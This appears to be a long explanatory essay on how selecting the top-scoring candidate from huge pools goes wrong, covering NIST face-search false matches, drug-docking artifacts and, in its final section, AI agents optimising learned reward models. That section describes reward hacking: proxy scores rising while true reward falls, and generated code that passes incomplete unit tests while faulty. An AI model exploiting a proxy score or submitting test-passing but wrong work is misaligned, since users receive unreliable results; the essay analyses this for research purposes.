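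NIST tests each algorithm as a sealed unit and does not describe how the algorithm makes this adjustment. One simple way would be to subtract from every score an amount that grows with the gallery. Suppose non-match scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To hold the FPIR at one in 1,000, the software would have to subtract 0.46 more in a gallery of 12 million than in one of 640,000. If true-match scores had a mean of 8 and the same spread, the miss rate would rise from 1.9% to 5.4%. An operator who raised the threshold by 0.46 would miss exactly the same people, so this method saves the operator work without making the search more accurate.

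The software could instead compare the top score with the next-highest scores in the same search. If one face scores 0.80 and the next ten score about 0.50, the probe resembles that face much more than any other. If the next ten score about 0.75, the probe resembles many people, perhaps because it is blurred, and the software could lower the top score. This might remove false matches that a fixed threshold would let through. But it could also suppress a true match when the next-highest scores belong to the target's relatives, or to other photographs of the target that the database lists as separate people.

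Each adjustment subtracts the same amount from every candidate's score within a search, so it does not change their order and cannot move a target above a stranger who scored higher.

### How the gallery's make-up shifts errors between groups

Stabilizing the scores also reduces differences in the FPIR between demographic groups, according to NIST. Without stabilization, a person's risk of a false match depends heavily on how many similar people are in the gallery.

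Grother gives false match rates for men aged 20 to 35 for an algorithm from the company Innovatrics at a single threshold. Two different men born in Poland match about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two born in Ghana about once in 1,550. A man from Poland and a man from Ghana match at most about once in a million. The risks below, for a man who is not in the gallery, come from putting these rates into NIST's formula for mixed galleries.

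| Young men in the gallery | FPIR for a man born in Ghana | FPIR for a man born in Poland |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 born in Ghana and 1,000 born in Poland | 48% | 4% |
| 100 born in Ghana and 1,900 born in Poland | 6% | 8% |

The algorithm confuses men born in Ghana with each other about 15 times as often as it confuses men born in Poland. But in the second gallery, the man born in Poland has a slightly higher risk because the gallery contains so many more men born in Poland. The percentages are high because the threshold was meant for comparing two photographs and is too lenient for a large search.

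Grother also reports that false match rates in actual searches differed between groups. At a threshold set to give a false match in one search in 500, false matches occurred in about one in 16 searches for women born in East Asia and about one in 1,300 for men born in Eastern Europe. An agency that searches mostly for people from a group with a high rate could therefore see far more false matches than expected from the overall FPIR.

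### Blurred and very small faces

A poor photograph makes a true match harder to find and can make a false match more likely. Grother shows a picture of only 32 by 24 pixels that scores highly against a photograph of a different person. He reports that both kinds of error increase as a head turns away from the camera.

This probably happens because the software produces a template from any image it receives. A tiny image contains few details that distinguish one person from another, so its template may largely reflect the blur or the general shape of a face. A threshold chosen with clear photographs then gives less protection against false matches than the operator expects. Grother recommends not running the software on images outside the normal range.

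In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) found that blurring the probe or reducing its resolution can substantially raise the FPIR in gallery searches. Under these conditions, accuracy differed much more between men and women than between African Americans and Caucasians. The researchers warn that accuracy could collapse when police search a gallery of ID-quality photographs with images from surveillance cameras. The probe in the Michigan search was a surveillance camera image.

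Poor images also raise the miss rate. Grother and colleagues tested algorithms on photographs from airport-style kiosks, where travelers often looked down at a screen or stood partly outside the frame. Even the more accurate algorithms often missed over 20% of the travelers who were in the gallery.

### Twins and other close lookalikes

Face search can falsely match twins even when the photographs are clear. Grother and colleagues added photographs of one twin from each pair to a gallery of 640,000 people, then searched for both twins. The twin in the gallery usually scored higher than the absent one. But absent identical twins very often scored above a threshold that would allow a false match in only one in 1,000 ordinary searches. The software correctly rejected some fraternal twins, including most of those from pairs of different sexes. All the algorithms tested gave similar results.

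No usable threshold removes this problem, because a threshold set above the scores of identical twins would also reject many true matches between photographs taken years apart.

According to Grother, about 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins. If one in seven of them had their twin in the gallery, searches for these people alone could produce a false match in about one search in 1,000, which is all the false matches that FPIR allows. The proportion in NIST's gallery is unknown, but Grother and colleagues estimate that hundreds of thousands of people in the mugshot collection are identical or fraternal twins.

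Like the artifacts in the previous section's invented search, twins score highly for a reason other than random error. The software measures likeness, and twins look alike. However, they don't usually outrank a true match. A twin is most likely to rank first when the target is missing from the gallery, which is also when a mistake is hardest to notice.

Some of the highest-scoring "false" matches in the test are correct. Police records sometimes list one person under two identities, so NIST counts an error when the software matches that person's photos across them. These record errors make the measured FPIR slightly too high and matter most at strict thresholds, where few truly false matches remain.

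### Checking whether the top-ranked person is really in the gallery

A threshold test uses only the score of the top-ranked photograph. *Are you in or out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) also uses the ranks of the same person's other photographs. These should also be near the top if that person is the one in the probe, but scattered further down if the first photograph matched by chance.

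Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts results into categories, to judge whether the target is in the gallery from the ranks of the top candidate's photographs. Suppose the gallery holds five photographs of the man who ranks first. Ranks of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 suggest that he is the person in the probe, while ranks of 1, 800, 4,000, 20,000 and 90,000 suggest that the probe shows someone else.

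The method was tested on two datasets with four face recognition programs. It worked for both mugshot-quality probes and probes degraded by blur, low resolution, air turbulence or sunglasses. It was effective only with programs trained by newer techniques, so an agency with older software could not rely on it.

The method needs several photographs of each person, which many license databases may not have. It may also misidentify an identical twin, because all the twin's photographs could rank highly. The same reasoning would have raised doubts about the match to Robert Williams in the Michigan search, because neither program returned his newer license photograph.

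### What the tests leave open

About a third of NIST's mugshot probes show someone who is in the gallery. NIST chose that proportion, and it doesn't measure how often police search for someone who is absent. The table shows why the proportion matters. It assumes that the software finds 96% of the people who are present and that each false positive search returns one wrong person.

| Searches whose target is in the gallery | PPV at an FPIR of one in 1,000 | PPV at an FPIR of one in 16 |
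|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 94% |
| 5% | 98% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 83% | 7% |

Police often cannot find out which row describes their own searches, because an unsolved case doesn't reveal whether the culprit was in the gallery.

Operators may also change the threshold during a search. Grother describes a procedure for Clearview AI's software in which an operator whose search returns nothing at a threshold of 45 may lower it to 42 and receive two leads. An FPIR measured at 45 understates the false positive rate of such searches. If operators lower the threshold whenever the first search returns nothing, the FPIR of the whole procedure equals the FPIR at 42, because every false match above 45 is also above 42.

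When the software returns a fixed number of candidates, only the reviewer can prevent a false identification. NIST's search tests leave out the reviewer's errors, which Grother says depend on training, fatigue, the time allowed and what else the reviewer knows about the case. He considers software far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially in large galleries. People may still be better at telling twins apart, or at ruling someone out because of a small feature that appears in only one of the two photographs, if the images are clear enough.

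## Drug-docking experiments with libraries from millions to billions of molecules

Chemists looking for new drugs now search libraries of molecules a thousand times larger than NIST's largest gallery, which held 12 million people. They can then make some of the highest-scoring molecules and test in a laboratory which are real targets. These experiments give direct evidence on whether the top of a list gets better or worse as the population grows.

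Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. A docking program estimates this fit for molecules that may exist only as computer models. It tries each molecule in hundreds or thousands of positions and a few hundred shapes. It calculates a score from the electrical attraction between molecule and protein, the contact between their atoms, and the energy needed to strip away the surrounding water. All three terms are approximate, because an exact calculation for a billion molecules would take far too long.

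In 2016, chemists could choose from about 3.5 million molecules in stock. Suppliers now also list molecules that nobody has made yet but that they can assemble on request from standard building blocks. Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, put the number of these molecules at close to 100 billion. The same program can score small and large libraries, so researchers can make the population a thousand times larger without changing the scoring method.

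Even as libraries grow, a laboratory usually tests only a few dozen molecules and seldom more than a few hundred. A hit is a tested molecule that binds to the protein, or blocks it, at a concentration below a chosen limit. The hit rate is the share of tested molecules that are hits, so it is the positive predictive value (PPV) of the candidates chemists chose to test. Chemists measure binding strength by a concentration called Ki, and a lower Ki means stronger binding.

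### Scores improve as the library grows

In 2023, chemists at the University of California, San Francisco reported docking between 344 million and about 1.7 billion molecules against each of three proteins: the dopamine D4 receptor, the sigma-2 receptor and a serotonin receptor. From each set of results, they drew 30 random samples at each of several sizes, rising in roughly threefold steps from 100,000 molecules to a billion where the library was large enough. They then examined the 5,000 best scores in each sample. Above a million molecules, each tenfold increase in library size improved these scores by about the same amount.

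Better scores are useful only if they go with better molecules. Chemists had already tested about 500 molecules for each of the D4 and sigma-2 receptors, chosen from across the range of scores. According to the review *G protein-coupled receptors*, the D4 hit rate fell almost steadily as scores worsened. For both proteins, the hit rate rose as scores improved and then reached a plateau. Larger libraries put more molecules, and more kinds of molecule, on this plateau.

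On the plateau, a molecule's exact rank is a poor predictor of its chance of binding, so a chemist can skip the highest ranks without losing much, as long as enough molecules below them are still on the plateau.

Many of the molecules added in larger libraries bound to their targets, even though they were unlike the ones chemists had favored. Chemists had often believed that screening worked because stock collections were full of molecules resembling drugs, natural products and the body's own chemicals. About 0.42% of the stock library was virtually identical to such a molecule, compared with 0.000022% of a make-on-demand library of 3.1 billion, so larger libraries might have contained a smaller share of binders. But the binders found in five large searches resembled these familiar molecules little more than two random molecules resemble each other.

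### The artifacts at the very top

The best score in each sample improved faster than the other high scores and, in the largest libraries, separated from them. When the UCSF chemists inspected the molecules with these best scores, they found scoring errors instead of an unusually good fit.

The errors differed between proteins. For D4, most of the top molecules would have to bend into strained shapes to fit the pocket. For sigma-2, the program had underestimated the energy needed to strip away water, or had used the wrong electrical charges or the wrong tautomer. Tautomers are forms of a molecule that differ mainly in where a hydrogen atom sits. If the library lists a form that the molecule rarely takes, the program scores that rare form. Wrong charges and tautomers also affected the results for the serotonin receptor.

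In the search of 1.3 billion molecules against sigma-2, over 98% of the top 100 had the wrong tautomer. These artifacts almost disappeared below rank 100,000. They therefore affected less than the top 0.01% of the library, but that part included every molecule that a chemist working down from the top would have tested.

Most false positives in docking are molecules with ordinary scoring errors, not artifacts. They appear throughout the ranked list, so skipping the top ranks does not avoid them.

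Chemists usually check a docking setup by mixing known binders with decoys, molecules that have similar physical properties but probably don't bind. The check for the serotonin receptor used 2,050 decoys. If one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact, a set of that size has about a 2% chance of containing one. Fixing each flaw after it appears helps, but docking against the next protein may expose a different one.

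To illustrate the effect of library size, the UCSF chemists held the artifact rate at 0.001%. At that rate, a library of a million molecules contains 10 artifacts, and a library of a billion contains 10,000. If artifacts outrank everything else and only the top 100 molecules are tested, artifacts account for 10 of the tests in the smaller search and all 100 in the larger one.

They also ran a simulation in which ordinary scores followed a normal distribution and artifacts followed one of two other distributions. In both cases, artifacts came to dominate the top of the list as the library grew. The simulation assumes that artifacts exist and score highly, so the sigma-2 result is stronger evidence that this happens in practice.

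### Picking across rank ranges

The chemists proposed spreading the tests over the ranked list. A laboratory would test 20 molecules from each of five bands (ranks 1–100, 101–1,000, 1,001–10,000, 10,001–100,000 and 100,001–1,000,000) instead of testing the top 100. In the simulation of large libraries, this cut the share of artifacts among the tested molecules from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

The simulation counted only artifacts, so it does not measure how many binders the method finds. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that 40% of the genuine molecules in the top 10,000 bind, as do 20% of those in the next band and 10% of those in the last. In the middle column, artifacts fill the first 1,000 places.

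| Molecules tested | Binders found if artifacts fill ranks 1–1,000 | Binders found if there are no artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0 | 40 |
| 20 from each of the five bands | 14 | 30 |
| 100 from ranks 1,001–10,000 | 40 | 40 |

Spreading the tests across the ranking finds ten fewer binders when there are no artifacts, but it keeps the search from failing completely when there are. A chemist who knows where the artifacts stop can do much better by testing only the ranks just below them. A few tests from each band would help locate that point before the laboratory uses the rest of its budget.

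Mailhot and colleagues compared earlier searches against D4, sigma-2 and AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that destroys some antibiotics. They concluded that a cutoff near the top one in 100,000 gives the highest hit rate while avoiding artifacts, which in their experience begin to appear at cutoffs stricter than one in a million. In a library of a billion molecules, these cutoffs are rank 10,000 and rank 1,000.

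The five bands suit only libraries of roughly that size. In a library of a million, the last band would cover the bottom 90% of molecules. Even in a library of a billion, the last two bands reach well below the AmpC plateau, which starts at about the top one in 250,000, or rank 4,000, so two-fifths of the tests would go to molecules with a lower chance of binding than those on the plateau.

### Scoring the top molecules again

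Another remedy is to rescore the leading candidates with a method that has different flaws. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tested this on AmpC. The second method, FACTS, estimates the effect of the surrounding water differently from the docking program. The study treated molecules as suspected artifacts if their docking scores were far better than expected from their FACTS scores.

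Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a chemist's account of the study, reports that the researchers began with more than 1,400 laboratory-tested molecules from a search of 1.7 billion. FACTS marked 268 of them as outliers, and 262 of those had shown no activity against AmpC. In screens against other proteins, it flagged 7% to 19% of the top docking results. It flagged no strong binders for six proteins and one for each of three others.

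For a new test, the researchers chose 128 molecules that had scored very high in the AmpC search and that nobody had yet made. They predicted that 39 were artifacts and 89 were plausible binders, then had all 128 made and tested.

| FACTS result | Tested | Active against AmpC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely artifact | 39 | 0 | 0% |
| Plausible | 89 | 51 | 57% |

None of the 39 molecules that FACTS, the second score, rejected were active. This is strong evidence that FACTS can recognize artifacts, although the true hit rate among such molecules could still be as high as about 7%. The filter removed about half of the inactive molecules and kept all the active ones, which roughly doubled the odds that a molecule was active, from 51:77 to 51:38. The size of this improvement depends on how many suspected artifacts the researchers chose to include in the set.

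The choice of second method also matters. A much slower calculation of binding energy identified 37 of the 39 suspects without flagging any confirmed binder. Another model of the surrounding water identified at most 24 of them and wrongly flagged nine binders. The comparison is biased toward FACTS, because the researchers had used it to choose the 39.

Sindt, Bret and Rognan (2025), in *On the Difficulty to Rescore Hits from Ultralarge Docking Screens*, applied eight rescoring methods to lists of tested molecules from ten successful large searches. The methods ranged from simple formulas to machine learning and quantum mechanics, and none could reliably separate binders from inactive molecules across all ten searches.

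These findings are compatible because the tasks differ. FACTS was used to find molecules with a gross scoring error. Sindt and colleagues tested whether each method could separate all the inactive molecules from the binders, including molecules with only ordinary errors. FACTS did not do that either, since 38 of the 89 molecules it passed were inactive.

In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) used newer deep-learning programs, which predict how a protein and a molecule fit together, to rescore 2,340 tested molecules from three large searches. The table shows how often each score ranks a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder, where 50% is no better than guessing. The AlphaFold3 score is the program's confidence in the molecule's position, and the Boltz-2 score is the predicted strength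 of binding.

| Protein | Docking score | Boltz-2 | AlphaFold3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-2 | 79% | 84% | 56% |
| D4 | about 71% | about 71% | 46% |
| AmpC | 77% | 68% | 61% |

Docking, which is about 10,000 times faster, did about as well overall as Boltz-2 and better than AlphaFold3. Kim and colleagues caution that the comparison may favor docking because docking had selected the molecules. However, the lists included molecules with mediocre and poor docking scores, chosen to test how the hit rate varies with score. Docking and the newer programs agreed only weakly, so combining them may work better than replacing one with the other.

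### Tests of whether a larger library raises the hit rate

A larger search can give better results overall even if artifacts rank at the top of its list. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared two searches against AmpC. Chemists tested 44 molecules from a library of 99 million in the first search, and 1,521 new molecules from a library of 1.7 billion in the second. In the second search, the hit rate was twice as high, the strongest binders were stronger, and the binders included more chemical frameworks. Hit rates also rose steadily as docking scores improved.

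The larger search found 50 times as many binders, but much of the increase came from testing 35 times as many molecules. *virtual screening validated*, a newsletter commentary, sums up the result as "larger means better". The evidence for AmpC suggests this, but the estimate for the smaller library is based on only 44 tests.

Mailhot and colleagues extended the comparison to 13.2 billion molecules. Because AmpC binds almost exclusively to negatively charged molecules, they docked all 360 million of these in the library and tested 241. They report hit rates of 2% for the library of 99 million molecules, 25% for 1.7 billion and 37% for 13.2 billion. The 2% corresponds to a single hit in 44 tests. The jump from 2% to 25% is far more than the doubling in the earlier paper, so the two papers evidently count hits differently or compare different subsets.

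A matched comparison between the two largest libraries is more convincing. Mailhot and colleagues compared the 187 best-scoring tested molecules from the search of 1.7 billion with 187 from the search of 13.2 billion. Of these, 27 from the larger search and 11 from the smaller one had a Ki below 13 micromolar. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise in about one in 100 comparisons. The best molecule from the larger search was almost four times as strong as the best from the smaller one.

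Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026), in *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, compared libraries that differed much more in size. The cannabinoid-2 receptor helps regulate inflammation.

| Library | Molecules tested | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 34 | 6 | about 17% |
| 2.6 billion | 290 | 49 | about 17% |

The overall hit rates of the two searches were practically the same. Rachman and colleagues conclude that the hit rate improved in the larger search, but this is true only among the molecules with the best scores. The best binders from the larger search bound at least 14 times more strongly than those from the smaller one. Some of them activated the receptor at very low concentrations, whereas none of the hits from the small library measurably affected the receptor's function.

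The comparison of hit rates is weak because the sample is small. Six hits in 34 tests are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 35%, so the larger library could have doubled the rate or halved it. The searches also used different receptor structures, one in the active state and one in the inactive state.

A third search in the same study, of 1.6 billion molecules, yielded at least 16 hits from 151 tests, or 11%. To save time, the researchers tried only a quarter as many positions and shapes for each molecule as in the other two searches. This suggests that searching more molecules in a fixed computing time may lower the hit rate, but the researchers did not follow up every promising molecule, so the true rate may be higher than 11%.

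Most of these experiments come from one group, led by Brian Shoichet at UCSF, and use its own docking program. Shoichet has co-founded companies that do docking and drug discovery, and Mailhot's coauthors include employees of Enamine, which sells the molecules. The laboratory tests are strong evidence that particular molecules bind, but weaker evidence that other groups would see the same gains with other programs and proteins.

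### Why better hit rates and an artifact-filled top can coexist

The 98% figure for sigma-2 describes the raw list, before anyone removed suspicious molecules. The chemists who tested AmpC and the cannabinoid receptor filtered their lists heavily. In the AmpC search of 1.7 billion molecules, the top-scoring group had 727 molecules, few of which lacked a negative charge. Most of those few were artifacts, and the chemists excluded them. In the cannabinoid searches, researchers removed strained molecules, which were the main kind of artifact in the D4 search.

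The researchers also tested lower-ranked molecules. In the largest AmpC search, 50,165 molecules scored above the cutoff, and Mailhot and colleagues spread their tests evenly across this range. Only about the first 13,200 were in the top one in a million, where artifacts begin to appear, so roughly three-quarters of the tests fell below that level. In the largest cannabinoid search, 164 million molecules passed the score cutoff, and filters reduced them to 75,003. The researchers then grouped similar molecules, inspected the best-scoring groups by eye and ordered 327 molecules. None of these experiments tested the unfiltered top 100.

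The 1.7-billion-molecule AmpC search had a higher hit rate than the search of the smaller library, even though filtering had not removed every artifact. The 268 outliers were almost a fifth of the molecules tested, and all but six were inactive. Leaving them out would have raised the hit rate by about a fifth.

A typical docking study tests too few molecules to tell whether a larger library has doubled its hit rate. If the true hit rate is 25%, a laboratory that tests 44 molecules will usually observe a rate between 14% and 39%. When the researchers drew smaller samples from their 1,521 AmpC results, the hit rate became stable only with several hundred molecules.

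The evidence supports searching a larger library if chemists screen out artifacts and also test some molecules below the highest ranks, rather than taking the top 100 from a list of a billion without further checks.

### What carries over to other searches

The UCSF chemists expect many of the top-ranked hits in laboratory and genetic screens to be artifacts too, though they did not test this. Some laboratories combine as many as a billion molecules, each labeled with a strand of DNA, and extract the ones that bind. According to *vScreenML v2.0*, many apparent hits from these mixtures fail when chemists remake them without the DNA. Sometimes the binding had depended on the label, which is a flaw in the test rather than random error.

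The rise in hit rates depends on the added molecules including more targets. Every extra billion molecules includes some that bind, and a few may bind better than anything in the smaller library. Enlarging a gallery brings no such gain when the search is for one wanted person who is already in it. Picking candidates from across the rank ranges also fails in that search, because the people between ranks 1,001 and 10,000 are almost certainly all wrong. An agent's choice among many acceptable actions is more like the drug search.

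A second score with different errors can help in either kind of search. In Michigan, requiring both programs to list a person would have excluded Robert Williams, but it would also discard some true matches from poor images.

Mailhot and colleagues' search method may offer another check. It scores a random sample of molecules, then repeatedly finds and scores others that resemble the best scorers. The molecules it found early were more often strong binders than the high scorers as a whole. The researchers think large families of similar high scorers are more promising than isolated ones. The face-search method that checks whether a person's other photographs also rank highly is based on similar reasoning.

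Chemists can also measure the result directly by making and testing the molecules they pick. A wrong pick costs them the price of making and testing one molecule, and each failure helps them locate the artifacts. Police cannot investigate a sample of people from each part of a candidate list to find where the false matches stop.

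## Agents that choose actions by a learned score

Chemists can make their highest-scoring molecules and test whether they bind, but a program that acts directly on its own highest score doesn't test its choice first. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe most optimization as a variant of one rule, arg max, which takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. An agent that follows this rule is searching its possible actions by score.

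| Part of the search | Face search | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Photographs in the gallery | Possible actions or answers |
| Target | The wanted person | A good action or answer |
| Score | Similarity to the probe | Reward or value predicted by a learned model |

For language models, the score often comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. It scores new answers by how much it predicts people would like them. The simplest way to use one is to have the language model generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-*n*).

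Agents differ from the earlier searches in that they generate their own candidates, so the base rate depends on their skill. A better language model writes a larger share of good answers, and a weak one may never write a good answer at all.

A language model can also keep adding answers to the pool for as long as someone pays for the computing, whereas Michigan's face search ended after 49 million photographs.

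Finally, training can move the agent toward the score's errors. In reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly adjust a model so that high-scoring answers become more common. An artifact that once appeared in one answer out of a million can become the model's usual answer. Best-of-*n*, by contrast, only chooses among *n* answers the model has written, so it makes any answer at most *n* times as likely as it was before.

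### Overestimated action values in Q-learning

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation, or state. After every step, it moves its estimate for the action it took toward the sum of the reward it received and the discounted highest estimate in the next state. Because of the optimizer's curse, that highest estimate tends to be too high.

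Thrun and Schwartz described this problem in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993). They considered programs that use an approximation, such as a neural network, instead of storing a separate value for every state and action. An approximation's errors may not disappear with practice.

Suppose the next state offers ten actions, each truly worth zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 1.54. If the discount is 0.9, the program passes 1.39 of that back to the action that led there. If the earlier state also offers ten such actions with independent errors, its highest estimate averages 1.39 + 1.54, or about 2.9. Over many such steps, the overestimate approaches 15.4.

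The bias can change the agent's choices because it does not raise every estimate by the same amount. It is larger where there are more actions or noisier estimates. An agent choosing between a state reliably worth 1 and the ten worthless actions would usually prefer the worthless ones, because their highest estimate averages 1.54.

In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt proposed keeping two sets of estimates learned from different experience. One set selects the action and the other supplies its estimated value. In this invented example, all three actions are worth zero.

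| Action | First set of estimates | Second set of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| B | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.6 | 0.1 |

Ordinary Q-learning with the first set would use that set's value for action A, 0.9. Double Q-learning also selects A from the first set but uses the second set's value, −0.3. Over many such cases the second value averages zero, because its errors did not affect the choice. Measuring a top candidate again removes the bias in the same way.

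Using separate estimates to choose an option and to value it can instead underestimate the best option's value. In Smith and Winkler's example of three options one point apart, a second, independent estimate of the chosen option would average 0.32 less than the best option's value, because the chosen option is sometimes not the best.

Q-learning has another protection when the rewards are real. If the agent tries an action it has overrated, the reward is lower than estimated and the estimate falls. When a learned model supplies the reward, the reward includes the model's error each time, so experience does not correct the overestimate.

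### Measuring the decline of true reward

Testing how far a reward model can be trusted requires true values for many answers, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a second reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used its judgments to make 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, kept a tenth for testing, and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then selected answers by the proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

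As *n* grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the average gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-*n*, they fitted this curve:

gold score = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

*d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*)

The language model's ordinary answers have an average gold score of zero, and *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from those answers. The coefficient α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly further selection counteracts this rise. The researchers chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its predictions with *n* as high as 60,000.

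The curve peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β. In the table, α is 1 and both values of β are invented.

| Answers drawn (*n*) | Gold score if β = 0.25 | Gold score if β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 150 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

In the middle column, the peak comes at about 150 answers. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it to about 24 million answers. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward models got larger, so larger models allowed selection from more answers before the peak. More training data also helped, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size.

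One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With *n* = 10, a proxy with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge". With *n* between 100 and 1,000, it selected an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With *n* = 30,000, it selected an answer about a pothole. The gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge (0.55 versus 0.48), so its scores are imperfect too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the difference between a rater's labels and what people really want.

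Independent, normally distributed errors would not have made the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length in answers that are already too long. This explanation fits the curves, but Gao and colleagues did not test it separately.

### Best-of-*n* experiments since 2025

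Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit on how far best-of-*n* can fall short of a good comparison strategy. The limit has two parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ *n*, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second is about √*n* × ε, where ε is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on ordinary answers.

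The square root arises because best-of-*n* makes any answer at most *n* times as likely, so the average squared error of the selected answers is at most *n* times the ordinary average. Taking the square root gives √*n* × ε. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, errors can reduce the reward by up to about 0.1 at *n* = 100 and by the whole range at *n* = 10,000. This is a worst case, in which the large errors occur in rare answers, but Huang and colleagues proved that in some cases the loss grows nearly this fast.

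They also tested best-of-8,192 with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with Phi-3-Mini's ordinary answers. GSM8K contains elementary school math problems, and MATH contains more advanced ones.

| Reward model's parameters | Best-of-8,192, GSM8K | Pessimistic method, GSM8K | Best-of-8,192, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% |
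| 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% |
| 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% |

With the smallest reward model, picking the best of 8,192 answers to GSM8K problems was worse than taking one at random. With the two largest, best-of-8,192 still helped considerably, although these figures don't show whether a smaller *n* would have been better. The model with 3 billion parameters did better on MATH than the one with 7 billion, so size is not the only thing that matters.

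The pessimistic method in the table sets a threshold score and picks an answer above it with probability proportional to how far the answer's score exceeds the threshold. This caps how much more likely any answer can become, however many answers the language model writes. Huang and colleagues proved that the method's guarantee does not weaken as *n* grows. In the tests it mainly helped with the weaker reward models, and many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favors it, because the researchers used its best setting but left *n* at 8,192 for best-of-*n*.

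Another approach is to find the value of *n* at which the true reward peaks. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) claim that as *n* grows, the true reward either moves in one direction or turns only once, which would make the peak easy to find. They state this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad, but it does hold if the average true value rises with the score and then falls.

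Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its score falls between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is 0.71 at *n* = 25, 0.06 at *n* = 500 and over 0.99 at *n* = 50,000. A developer who stopped increasing *n* when the reward first fell would miss the higher reward at large *n*.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer version of best-of-*n*, which picks one of the *n* answers at random but strongly favors high scores. In one experiment, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and altered the score so that, within the top 5%, higher scores meant lower true reward. From about *n* = 50, the tuned soft version earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n*. Fifty draws are enough for the altered scores to affect the result because they have a 92% chance of including an answer from the top 5%.

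To tune these methods, a developer needs true scores for a sample of answers. Finding a peak near *n* = 1,000 requires true scores for answers in roughly the top 0.1%, and a small random sample is unlikely to include many of those. When a trained proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was to make no selection.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that best-of-*n* accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls as *n* grows. With the paper's own method, another that lowers uncertain scores, accuracy kept improving with *n* in the tests.

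### When a checker accepts some wrong answers

A system can also generate answers until one passes a check. A programmer might have a language model write code until it passes a set of unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. If the tests miss some errors, more attempts will produce more passing code but won't make it any more reliable.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for one question. If *s* is the chance that a single answer passes, and PPV is the share of passing answers that are correct, then:

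chance of submitting a correct answer after *N* tries = PPV × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The second factor approaches 1 as *N* grows, so the PPV is a ceiling. The table assumes a checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones.

| Share of answers that are correct | Success with 1 try | With 10 tries | With 100 tries | Chance that 100 tries include a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
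| 50% | 45% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 10% | 9% | 51% | 67% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 7% | 15% | 63% |

Like the PPV in the earlier examples, the ceiling is lower when the base rate is lower, so repeated sampling works worst on the questions that are hardest for the model.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on simple programming tasks. They used a benchmark's standard unit tests as the checker and a much longer set of tests to judge whether a program was actually correct. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

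Among answers that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, several weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each faulty program that passed a penalty of 4, and treated computing as free. The best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. With this penalty, submitting a passing program is worthwhile only if the PPV exceeds 80%. The PPV drops with more attempts because the models solve the easy tasks early and mostly hard ones remain. The best limit was much higher for some other models, especially when errors carried a smaller penalty, and the researchers could not explain why.

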